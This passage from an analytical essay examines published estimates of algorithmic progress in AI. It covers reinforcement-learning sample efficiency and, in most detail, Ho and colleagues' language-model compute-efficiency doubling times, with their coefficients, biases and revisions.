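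The fivefold saving also probably doesn't measure better algorithms alone. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers rewrote the code, enlarged the network's inputs and adapted to new versions of the game. They used techniques they called surgery to carry the trained network across these changes more than twenty times. Rerun started with the final code and the final game. Its saving came partly from better methods and partly from not having to relearn a changing game, and Hernandez and Brown concede that they cannot separate the two. In another respect, the fivefold figure understates the saving. Rerun eventually won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, so it must have matched that system with less than the full 150 petaflop/s-days.

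Hernandez and Brown defend the relevance of both games by calculating that further gains of only 3× in Go and 5× in Dota 2 over the following five years would raise the games' long-run rates of progress above ImageNet's. This is a reasonable way to discount a short burst of progress, provided the first gains, eightfold in Go and fivefold in Dota 2, were real.

### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

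In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and learns from the rewards it receives. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimated trends in sample efficiency from dozens of published results. It defined sample efficiency as one divided by the number of samples, or interactions with the environment, that a system needs to reach a given score. Its doubling times therefore describe sample efficiency, not effective compute.

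Dorner used published results rather than retraining any systems. He searched the papers that cited each benchmark and followed their references until he found no new results. From each paper's training curve, which plots score against samples, he read how many samples the system needed to first reach the target score. He then recorded the fewest samples any system had needed by each paper's publication date, and fitted an exponential trend to those records. A paper that set no record still adds a point at the old record, so long periods without progress slow the trend.

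| Benchmark family | Input | Targets | Doubling times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median score over 57 games | Pixels | 4 | 10 to 18 months | 13 months |
| MuJoCo tasks in the gym and rllab toolkits | Simulator state | 10 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Pixels | 12 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and the tasks in the second row mostly consist of making a simulated body move forward. The Control Suite uses the same simulator, but the systems in Dorner's sample had to work from images. The four Atari targets are the scores of four earlier agents. The oldest, DQN from 2015, gives a doubling time of 11 months, and the strongest, C51 from 2017, gives 18 months.

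For the state-based tasks, Dorner used two scores per task, and the doubling time is shorter at the higher score every time.

| Task | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D (1,000 and 3,000) | 14.6 months | 10.9 months |
| HalfCheetah (2,000 and 6,000) | 8.8 months | 7.3 months |
| Humanoid (2,000 and 6,000) | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Hopper (1,000 and 3,000) | 24 months | 8 months |
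| Ant (1,000 and 3,000) | 16.4 months | 11.6 months |

This fits the argument, made about ImageNet, that harder targets make algorithms look more important. The Atari and Control Suite results do not fit it. On Atari, the two stronger baselines have the longer doubling times. In the Control Suite, ten of the twelve estimates lie between 3.7 and 4.5 months, whatever the score. The two exceptions are the higher scores on Cheetah Run, at 8.5 and 9.2 months.

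Most of the trends are based on somewhat more than ten papers, but those papers contain fewer distinct records. The C51 target is the extreme case, because the record changed only once in three years. Dorner also tried fitting only the papers that set a record, and treating the record as a continuous step function up to a chosen end date.

| Atari target | All papers | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
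|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

For three of the targets, the choice of method changes the doubling time by a factor of two at most. For C51, the doubling time ranges from 1.2 to 42.6 months. Its record changed only once, so the records-only fit is a line through two points and leaves out the years of stagnation that followed. Carrying old records forward steadies the trend, but the repeated points are not new evidence, so a standard error that counted them as independent would be too small.

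Some biases affect every method. Researchers usually tuned their systems for the best final score rather than for learning from few samples, but this changed over the period, so some of the measured progress may reflect a change in their goals. Dorner cites later work that retuned Rainbow, an Atari agent from 2017, and improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold when samples were scarce. The Control Suite results are the least certain because the benchmark dates only from 2018. If its trend for the Walker Walk task continued, a system would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

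### Ranges across targets are not confidence intervals

The ranges of 10 to 18, 5 to 24 and 4 to 9 months run from the smallest to the largest estimate in each family. They are not confidence intervals, and Dorner does not present them as such. They mostly reflect how much tasks and scores differ. Even if he had measured every doubling time perfectly, the range for state-based control could have been 5 to 24 months. It could also have been narrow with poor estimates throughout, for instance if they all relied on the same few papers.

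Adding tasks can widen but never narrow the gap between the smallest and largest estimates, while it normally narrows a confidence interval for the average.

Dorner's figures allow a rough interval for a typical state-based task. Averaging the two scores for each task on a logarithmic scale, and treating the five tasks as a random sample of possible tasks, gives a doubling time of 10 months, with a 95% interval of 6 to 17 months. This interval is probably too narrow, because the same algorithms set records on several tasks and Dorner chose popular benchmarks, where progress may have been unusually fast.

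Later summaries make it easy to mistake Dorner's range across tasks for a confidence interval. Ho and colleagues give his doubling times as 5 to 18 months, depending on the domain and the threshold, though the full span in his tables is 3.7 to 24 months. The 5-to-18-month range resembles their own result for language models, 5 to 14 months, which is a 95% confidence interval for one average rate. A chart in their paper also uses the same marker for "central estimates or ranges". Forecasters convert the published confidence intervals into standard errors, and anyone who did the same with 5 to 18 months would be treating differences between tasks as sampling error.

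### Why fewer samples need not mean less compute

Training compute in reinforcement learning is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the compute spent on each one. Many of the methods behind Dorner's trends need fewer samples because they spend more compute on each. They store past samples and learn from each several times, or train a second network to correct the first network's errors. Retuning Rainbow included a 32-fold increase in compute per sample. If a tenfold saving in samples required that increase, the compute needed for the same score roughly tripled.

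Dorner thinks most improvements took far less compute than this. The versions of DQN that dominate his Atari results all used networks of the same size. But he did not measure compute, so the doubling time for compute efficiency could be longer or shorter than the one for sample efficiency.

Where simulated data is easy to generate, developers may have good reason to use samples inefficiently. Berner and colleagues found that training on each Dota 2 sample two or three times could halve the speed of training, and that eight times could prevent the system from learning to play well. They designed OpenAI Five to use each sample about once. On Atari, the number of frames in the largest training runs grew from 200 million to 90 billion per game in about five years, doubling about every seven months. The record score doubled every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million.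 Dorner infers that about half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute together. These growth rates are estimated from few records, and he calls them fairly uncertain.

### Newer results and other fields

No later study appears to have repeated Dorner's analysis. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the 2023 agent Bigger, Better, Faster reached superhuman average scores on Atari after two hours of play per game. DQN's 200 million frames amount to 39 days of play, about 460 times as much. Over the eight years between the two agents, this implies that sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, the same rate as Dorner's trend for the DQN target. The match is weak support for that trend, because the comparison has only two points and the two agents' scores are not equivalent.

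The published evidence on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text, consists of comparisons between particular models. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained a model with 35 million parameters to a perplexity comparable to that of models with 15 billion and 100 billion. The 15-billion-parameter model is over 400 times larger, but the ratio of training compute may differ because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, found that newer architectural components make training more efficient, and that at small scale they matter more than the number of parameters. Neither paper fits a trend over time, so neither gives a doubling time or an interval.

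Image generation has more compute figures, but they rarely compare models at equal quality. *Diffusion models* generate images by gradually removing noise, and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) compares them with StyleGAN2, an earlier generator of a different type. On pictures of cats, the diffusion model used 92 processor-days against 115 and produced better images by the usual measure. This 1.25× reduction is therefore a lower limit on the gain at equal quality, so it gives only an upper limit on the doubling time.

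*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) shows how much an estimate of progress depends on which competing model is used for comparison. One competing generator had 1.67 times the new model's training budget, and another had 17.6 times. If both matched the new model's quality and the two comparisons covered the same period, the second would imply a doubling time less than a fifth as long as the first.

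## How the language-model interval of 5 to 14 months was obtained

There are far more comparable results for language models than for games or translation. For years, papers on language modelling reported perplexity on the same few test texts, often with the model's size and the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues collected these results and fitted an equation to them, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images. In their March 2024 version, the median doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which they round to 5 to 14. A revised version later that year has a median of 6.1 months and a wider interval, but Tadepalli's 2026 forecast still uses the March figures.

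### The dataset

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The scores come from three benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text.

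Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, and ran 25 evaluations themselves. The fit requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and training dataset size. According to an appendix, 370 models have all four, but according to the main text, only about 231 were available for analysis. Exclusions may explain part of the gap, since Ho and colleagues left out compressed models, models that look up text in a database, and other types that probably respond differently to scale.

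They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed another 50 or so according to the main text and 35 according to an appendix. The fit may therefore use only about 180 models, although their counts by architecture (103 transformers and 127 others) still add up to 230.

The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the early part of the trend depends on the few from before 2017. Nearly all of those are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

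### From a scaling law to a doubling time

The equation extends the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A larger model shrinks only the second term, so with too little data the loss can stay high even for a very large model.

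Ho and colleagues let both terms shrink over time as well:

loss = A × e^(−α_year × t) / N^α_param + B × e^(−β_year × t) / D^β_data

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. They dropped E because they could not estimate it well from their data. A and B have separate values for each of the three benchmarks, since some texts are harder to predict than others, and the other four coefficients are shared, which leaves ten quantities to estimate. They chose this equation from about 90 candidates by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well each candidate predicted the omitted model's results.

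Like effective compute, effective data and effective parameters are the actual amounts multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Their doubling times are again ln 2 times a scaling coefficient divided by a yearly one:

T_data = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

T_param = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because each parameter takes about six operations per training token. Effective compute is therefore proportional to effective parameters times effective data, and the two growth rates add:

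1 / T_compute = 1 / T_param + 1 / T_data

This last step treats doubling effective data as equivalent to doubling effective parameters. That is true only if the developer divided compute optimally between the two, because at that point a small percentage increase in either lowers the loss equally. Many developers did not divide it optimally, and the ratio of parameters to training data varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset.

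Ho and colleagues therefore tried a second calculation. They worked out how far the loss falls when a developer doubles compute and divides it optimally, then how long better algorithms alone take to produce the same fall. The median was 8.6 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.5 months. The close match supports the arithmetic but is hardly independent evidence, because the two calculations use the same fitted equation and are nearly equivalent when compute is divided optimally.

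### Working through the published coefficients

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year, parameter term (α_year) | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| Parameters (α_param) | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| Year, data term (β_year) | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
| Data (β_data) | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |

The doubling time for data efficiency is 0.693 × 0.040 / 0.036 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months. For parameter efficiency it is 0.693 × 0.068 / 0.004 = 11.8 years. Data efficiency therefore doubles 1.30 times a year and parameter efficiency 0.08 times. Together they give 1.38 doublings a year, or one every 8.7 months.

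The reported median of 8.4 months comes from 100 bootstrap refits, so it doesn't have to match this figure exactly. Rounding could also explain the difference, since coefficients that round to the published values give results from 8.4 to 9.0 months.

Taken literally, these estimates imply that about 94% of algorithmic progress came from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters. The equation also cannot separate better use of data from better data, so cleaner training text counts as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues extend the trend from 2014 to 2023 and get a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for small training runs.

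### Why the total is better determined than its parts

Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero, since both intervals include it. The data therefore do not establish an improvement in parameter efficiency or in data efficiency. Yet the interval for compute efficiency, 4.5 to 14.3 months, excludes zero progress.

This happens because the errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated. Both coefficients describe a fall in loss over time among models of the same size with the same amount of data, and the dataset contains little information about which term was shrinking. A resample that attributes more of the fall to data therefore attributes less to parameters. The next table varies the division between α_year and β_year while holding their sum at 0.040 and the two exponents at their published values.

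| α_year | β_year | Parameter doubling time | Data doubling time | Compute doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.000 | 14 months | none | 14.1 months |
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 28 months | 17 months | 10.5 months |
| 0.004 | 0.036 | 11.8 years | 9 months | 8.7 months |
| −0.020 | 0.060 | −28 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |

The separate doubling times vary widely, and in the last row parameter efficiency gets worse every year. But the compute doubling time stays between about 7 and 14 months, within the published interval.

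If the errors in the two yearly coefficients were unrelated and the exponents were known exactly, the published standard errors would give a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 3.2 doublings a year, and the study would have found no statistically significant progress. The actual interval is 0.8 to 2.7 doublings a year, about half as wide.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the correlation with a separate set of 1,000 resamples, in which α_year + β_year was positive 95.2% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval for the sum would still include zero, because 4.8% of the sums were zero or below and the interval cuts off only 2.5% of resamples at each end.

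However, the sum can be negative while the rate of progress is positive, because the rate divides each coefficient by its exponent, which gives β_year about 1.7 times as much weight as α_year. For example, if α_year = −0.030 and β_year = 0.025, the sum is negative but the compute doubling time is 45 months. This may be why Ho and colleagues can describe the compute doubling time as always positive. Their interval is at least consistent with that. Negative doubling times sort below all the positive ones, so the lower end would have been negative if more than two or three of the 100 refits had given negative doubling times.

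### Small exponents and selection bias

The compute doubling time depends on the exponents as much as on the yearly coefficients, and the exponents are surprisingly small. Whitfill points out that experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithm fixed find a data exponent of about 0.37, but the fitted value is 0.040. If the true exponent were 0.37 and β_year stayed at 0.036, data efficiency would double every seven years instead of every nine months. Whitfill's first-pass estimate that the study overstates progress about ninefold comes from this difference.

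Ho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over that range, the Chinchilla law and an earlier scaling law with much smaller exponents predict similar slopes, so the two are hard to tell apart using these data.

Leaving out the irreducible loss, E, probably matters too. If half of a model's loss is irreducible, a change that cuts the reducible half by 10% cuts the total by only 5%, so fitting an equation without E to the same data gives a smaller exponent. It also gives a smaller yearly coefficient, and the two reductions largely cancel in the ratio. Replacing β_data with 0.37 while keeping the small β_year therefore likely makes the correction too large.

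Ho and colleagues refitted the equation with an irreducible loss term and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. The exponents hardly changed. But the estimated irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero to three decimal places, so the fitted equation was almost identical to the original. The refit therefore does not show how the results would change if the irreducible loss were substantial, as it presumably is for real text.

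Selection bias could still make the exponent too small. Whitfill notes that a developer whose algorithms are already ahead has less reason to collect more data, so better algorithms would go with smaller datasets. It is also plausible that better algorithms go with larger datasets, because companies with strong data engineering may have strong algorithms too.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran simulations using the study's dates and dataset sizes and a true doubling time of 18 months for data efficiency. The regression typically returned about 9 months when unobserved algorithm quality was correlated at −0.5 with dataset size, and about 50 months when the correlation was +0.5. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, because it depends on how much algorithms are assumed to differ between developers. But the simulations show that a published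 value near 9 months could arise from progress half as fast, and the bootstrap interval does not account for this.

Because the exponents are small, small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in compute. Ho and colleagues state that loss falls roughly as the 1/20 power of compute. Their coefficients imply an exponent closer to 1/40, because parameters and data each grow more slowly than compute when both increase. A 1% reduction in loss would require 22% more compute with an exponent of 1/20 and 49% more with 1/40.

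### Older architectures and changes of pace

The switch to transformers could account for much of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues added a term for it and found that transformers lower the loss by 4.6% at a given model size, amount of data and date. They converted this into a 7.2-fold reduction in compute for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That reduction equals almost three doublings, and removing them from nine years of progress at the published rate would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to about 11.

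They therefore refitted the equation to the other architectures alone, which left about half the data. The median doubling time was 8.8 months, with an interval of −30.6 to 34.8. If the ends of the interval are percentiles of the refitted doubling times, at least 2.5% of the refits had negative doubling times, meaning that algorithms were getting worse. Whether the full proportion was 3% or 30% cannot be determined from the interval. The similar median is therefore little evidence that older architectures improved at the same pace.

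Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. They gave the equation one rate of progress before a cutoff year and another after it, for each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. The median doubling time was shorter in the later period for every cutoff. The difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff, and they conclude there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

They also call the test underpowered, meaning it had little chance of detecting a moderate change. A rough calculation supports this. The full interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3 on a log scale. If each period had half the information, the doubling times would have to differ about fivefold for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real test was probably weaker, because the early period has far fewer models and each period covers a shorter span of years.

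The large difference at 2017 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could reflect the arrival of the transformer or come from a handful of early models. Testing five cutoffs also made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

### Comparing models of similar quality

A more direct method is to find models with similar perplexity and see how much less compute the later ones used. Ho and colleagues did this for three reference models.

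| Reference model | Range of loss | Equivalent perplexity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 17.6 to 21.3 | 14.9 months |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 16.3 to 18.7 | 5.9 months |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.5 to 10.2 | 6.9 months |

The results fall on both sides of the 8.4-month estimate, but they differ by a factor of 2.5. The difficulty of the target is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two, because their loss ranges overlap. More likely, the trends differ because each depends on only a few models with known training compute.

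The models in each group also differ in quality. If loss falls as the 1/20 power of compute, moving from the top of the Gopher range to the bottom would take about 75 times as much compute. A trend within that range could easily reflect these differences as well as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues do not rely on this method because it depends on the choice of reference model and uses little data.

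### Models from the same paper and repeated training data

Keeping at most three models per paper only partly solves the problem of related results. In another check, Ho and colleagues put back the models that the limit had excluded, including all 14 from one paper, and estimated the correlation between errors within a paper at about 0.45. They then resampled whole papers and got a median of 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

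They call this consistent with the main result, and the median and upper end are close, but the lower end, which corresponds to the fastest progress, moves much more. In doublings per year, the interval goes from 0.8–2.7 to 0.9–4.1, about 1.7 times as wide, even though this fit includes more models. By assuming independence, the main analysis therefore probably leaves out some uncertainty about how fast progress could have been.

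The coefficients from this check also show how poorly the data separate parameter efficiency from data efficiency. The parameter doubling time drops from 12 years to 2 years and the data doubling time rises from 9 to 16 months, but the compute doubling time is still 9.7 months.

How "training data" is defined makes a larger difference. The main analysis sets D to the number of tokens in the dataset, but a developer can train on the same tokens many times. Each pass uses more compute, so 6 × N × D understates training compute for any model trained for several passes. In their revised version, Ho and colleagues mention papers that report between 100 and 1,000 passes.

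| Definition of D in the March analysis | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Tokens seen during training, known cases only | 3.5 months | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Tokens seen, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 months | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, known cases only | 5.7 months | 1.7 to 28.0 |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.2 months | 4.8 to 18.1 |

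Ho and colleagues conclude that the result is robust to the definition. The two rows that assume one pass agree with the main estimate, but partly because of that assumption. For the about 90 models with no reported number of passes, it sets tokens seen equal to dataset size, as in the main analysis. The rows that use only known cases have shorter medians and much wider intervals. Dropping the 90 models could account for some of that, so it is hard to say how much comes from the definition.

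### Noise in the perplexity scores

Papers measure perplexity in different ways. If later papers tended to use methods that give lower perplexity, the fit would count the difference as algorithmic progress, and the interval would not reflect this error.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. The last column below expresses each difference in evaluation or training data as years of progress at that rate.

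| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | Fell from 8.27 to 5.59 in one comparison | 3.7 years |
| Splitting words into smaller pieces instead of using whole words | Falls by about 30% | 3.4 years |
| Undoing formatting left by word-level processing of WikiText | Falls by about 10% | 1 year |
| Moving through the test text in larger steps, which leaves the model less context | Rises by up to about 10% | −0.9 years |

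Ho and colleagues reply that a fall of 10% every year is much larger than any plausible yearly change in average evaluation practice. This is a good reason to doubt that evaluation drift explains most of the trend, but the exact rate is less certain because a few one-time changes could still account for a noticeable part of it. For instance, if smaller word pieces lowered perplexity by 30% for a third of the models after 2018, the average for that period would include the equivalent of about one year of progress that did not come from better use of compute.

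To test the effect of tokenization (how a model divides text into tokens), they added a term for vocabulary size. The median changed only slightly, to 8.0 months, with an interval of 4.0 to 17.1 months. They suggest this is because most models evaluated on a given benchmark have similar vocabularies. But that similarity also limits what the test can show, because the separate constants for each benchmark already account for most of the differences in vocabulary.

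In March, Ho and colleagues expected differences in training text to have little effect because they believed most of their models had trained on large general collections. When they later classified every model, they found that about 85% had trained on the benchmark's training set but not its test set, and about 2% had trained on neither. The remaining models, around 13%, had also trained on the test text, so they could score well by memorising it. Refitting the equation to the 85% alone gave a median of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months in the revised analysis, so the excluded models do not seem to drive the estimate.

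Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, may matter more. It has grown over the years, and longer contexts lower perplexity. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer contexts could have lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They did not control for this, and they regard longer contexts as possibly an important form of algorithmic progress, which is reasonable because new methods made long contexts practical. But measuring how much algorithms improved at a fixed context length would mean removing 10% to 60% of the yearly gain, which would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

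## How data corrections and model choice changed the language estimate

Later in 2024, Ho and colleagues published a revised version of their study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They had reviewed their dataset again, fixed the errors they found, and changed how they combined results from different equations. An appendix gives the old and new doubling times in months, with 95% intervals.

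| Estimate | March version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

For the preferred equation, the fast end of the interval fell from 4.5 to 2.4 months, while the slow end hardly changed. In doublings per year, the interval widened from 0.8–2.7 to 0.8–5.0.

### How the corrections moved the estimate

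Ho and colleagues do not list the corrections. They note that the change was well within the uncertainty they had already reported, and the new estimate of 6.1 months lies inside the old interval. But that interval measures how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of AI models, and the sample hardly changed. Both versions report around 231 usable models, with the same split between transformers and other architectures, so the two estimates share most of their sampling error. Chance in the resampling would typically move a median of 100 refits by only about 5%, so the 27% drop mainly reflects mistakes in the original data.

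On a log scale, the drop is about as large as the standard error implied by the old interval. Errors that could be found by rechecking therefore mattered about as much as sampling error, and the bootstrap accounted for them only partly, if at all.

The coefficients show where the change came from.

| Coefficient | March version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Year, parameter term (α_year) | 0.004 | −0.001 |
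| Parameters (α_param) | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Year, data term (β_year) | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Data (β_data) | 0.040 | 0.030 |

The two yearly coefficients add up to 0.037, almost the same as the earlier 0.040, so at a given model size and amount of data, language models improved at about the same pace in both fits. The corrections made algorithmic progress look faster mostly by lowering the data exponent, which fell by a quarter. If extra data lowers the loss by less, it takes a larger increase in data to match a year of better algorithms. The doubling time for data efficiency falls from 9.2 months to 0.693 × 0.030 / 0.038 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months, and parameter efficiency now contributes nothing.

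The alternative fits moved in the same direction.

| Variation | March median | NeurIPS median | NeurIPS 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Compute divided optimally between model size and data | 8.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Added term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Added irreducible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Resampling whole papers | 8.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |

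The corrections lowered these medians by 27% to 44%. In March the medians had all been between 8.0 and 8.8 months, which looked like strong evidence of robustness, but the checks reused the same dataset and so couldn't reveal errors in it.

Direct comparisons between AI models of similar quality, however, suggest slower progress than a 6.1-month doubling time. In the March version, three reference models gave doubling times of 5.9 to 14.9 months. The NeurIPS version drops the comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher, which had given the two fastest results. It has only two reference models, Megatron-LM at 11.7 months and ALiBi, a transformer variant, at 16.6 months. Both values lie above the preferred equation's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Ho and colleagues compare them with the wider combined interval, which contains both. This is weak evidence against 6.1 months, because each comparison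 uses only a handful of AI models from a few recent years.

### Why the abstract gives 2 to 22 months

In the NeurIPS abstract, Ho and colleagues again give a halving time of approximately eight months, but the interval is now around 2 to 22 months, at a 90% confidence level. The eight-month figure also comes from a different estimate. In March it was the preferred equation's 8.4 months rounded down, and it is now the combined estimate of 7.5 months rounded up.

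| NeurIPS result | Median | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Several equations combined | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The change from "5 to 14" to "2 to 22" therefore has three causes. The data corrections and the disagreement between equations widened the interval, while the lower confidence level narrowed it. Comparing the two abstracts directly would thus understate how much the uncertainty grew.

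The main text labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval. This must be a slip, because an appendix calls the same range a 90% interval, as the abstract does, and the 95% interval elsewhere is 0.9 to 24.6 months. The wrong label would lead a forecaster who converts the interval into a standard error to a value 16% too small. (There are other small inconsistencies. One appendix gives the lower end of the preferred equation's 95% interval as 2.4 months and another as 2.6.)

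Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of these intervals, with good reason, but report it for transparency. A doubling time of 0.9 months would multiply efficiency by about 10,000 every year. Even 1.7 months, sustained for the nine years from 2014 to 2023, would mean a total gain of 10¹⁹, and Ho and colleagues find no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. At the slow end, 22.5 months would mean a total gain of 28-fold, which is much harder to rule out. In practice, the wider interval mostly adds plausible rates of progress that are slower than any in the old one.

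### Where the older interval survives

On Epoch AI's summary page for the study, Ho and colleagues still give a doubling time of 5 to 14 months. They also credit the Chinchilla scaling law, which improved the balance between model size and data, with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. That figure dates from a version of the paper in which Chinchilla cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4. In the NeurIPS version, the factor is 1.25 to 1.6, which equals only about two to five months of progress at the revised doubling times.

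The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes its range of 2× to 6× a year to a 2024 study. This range is probably the March interval, since 4.5 to 14.3 months converts to 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The revised 95% interval for the same equation converts to 1.8× to 32× a year.

Tadepalli also uses the March interval, and applies its width to a second input, an estimate of efficiency gains that do not depend on scale, which has no interval of its own. On a log scale, the March interval implies a standard deviation of 0.29. The revised interval for the preferred equation would raise it to 0.46, and the combined interval to 0.84. Because the rate of efficiency progress already contributes more uncertainty to Tadepalli's forecast than any other input, substituting either interval could change the forecast considerably.

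### Choosing among 90 fits

The preferred equation was one of 15 candidates. They differ mainly in whether algorithms improve the use of parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients may vary between the three benchmarks. A few differ in other ways, for instance by giving transformers their own scaling exponents or letting the exponents change over time.

Ho and colleagues fitted each of the 15 equations with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, for 90 fits in total. They scored each fit by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the test error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual loss of the omitted AI models. The table gives each equation's lowest test error across the six penalty strengths. Its last row is a comparison equation that is not one of the 15.

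| Equation | March test error | NeurIPS test error |
|---|---|---|
| One rate of progress for all benchmarks (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Separate rates for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Progress only in the use of data | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
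| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

Leaving out algorithmic progress raises the error by about a third, so the data favour some progress, but they constrain its rate much less. An error of 0.048 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 in the loss, or about 25% in perplexity. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so the typical miss is as large as two years of progress.

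The equations in the rows for progress only in data and only in parameters predict almost equally well, yet they can imply very different doubling times. With the preferred equation's revised exponents, a yearly coefficient of 0.037 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months if applied entirely to the data term and 18.7 months if applied entirely to the parameter term. The actual gap will differ because each equation has its own fitted exponents. The doubling time depends on how the effect is divided between date and scale, but predicting a score requires only their combined effect.

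Cross-validation is also a fairly lenient test here. The dataset can include up to three AI models from one paper, so when one is omitted, the others often remain to help predict it.

### One rate or three

In March, the equation with separate rates for each benchmark had the lowest error of all 90 fits, at 0.0485. The preferred equation, which uses a single rate, had an error of 0.0486. Ho and colleagues chose it because it was simpler and easier to interpret, which was reasonable with errors this close. They said it had two fewer coefficients, though the equations they list have ten and fourteen.

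The preferred equation is harder to justify on prediction alone in the NeurIPS version. Ho and colleagues still say that it performs "essentially as well", but its lowest error is now 11% above that of the separate-rates equation. Ten of the other 14 candidates also do better according to the table of test errors, although a chart in the same paper ranks the preferred equation fifth.

This might mean that progress ran at different rates on different benchmarks, but the advantage depends on the strength of the penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.0025 to 0.005 increases the separate-rates error from 0.0422 to 0.0464, almost level with the single-rate equation, and at stronger penalties the single rate predicts slightly better. Two of the three benchmarks also share a test set, so those two are hardly separate fields.

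Neither version shows that the three rates are equal. Prediction errors would likely be similar if the rates were the same, but also if they differed substantially and the data were too noisy to show it. Data from around 200 AI models, all tested on predicting English text, are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### The equation that used only total compute

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing model size and data with total training compute, C = 6 × N × D. Leaving out any irreducible loss, the equation is

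loss = A × e^(−α_year × t) / C^α_compute

This gave a compute doubling time, calculated as ln 2 × α_compute / α_year, of roughly 1 to 5 months. They rejected that estimate, although the method seems the natural choice.

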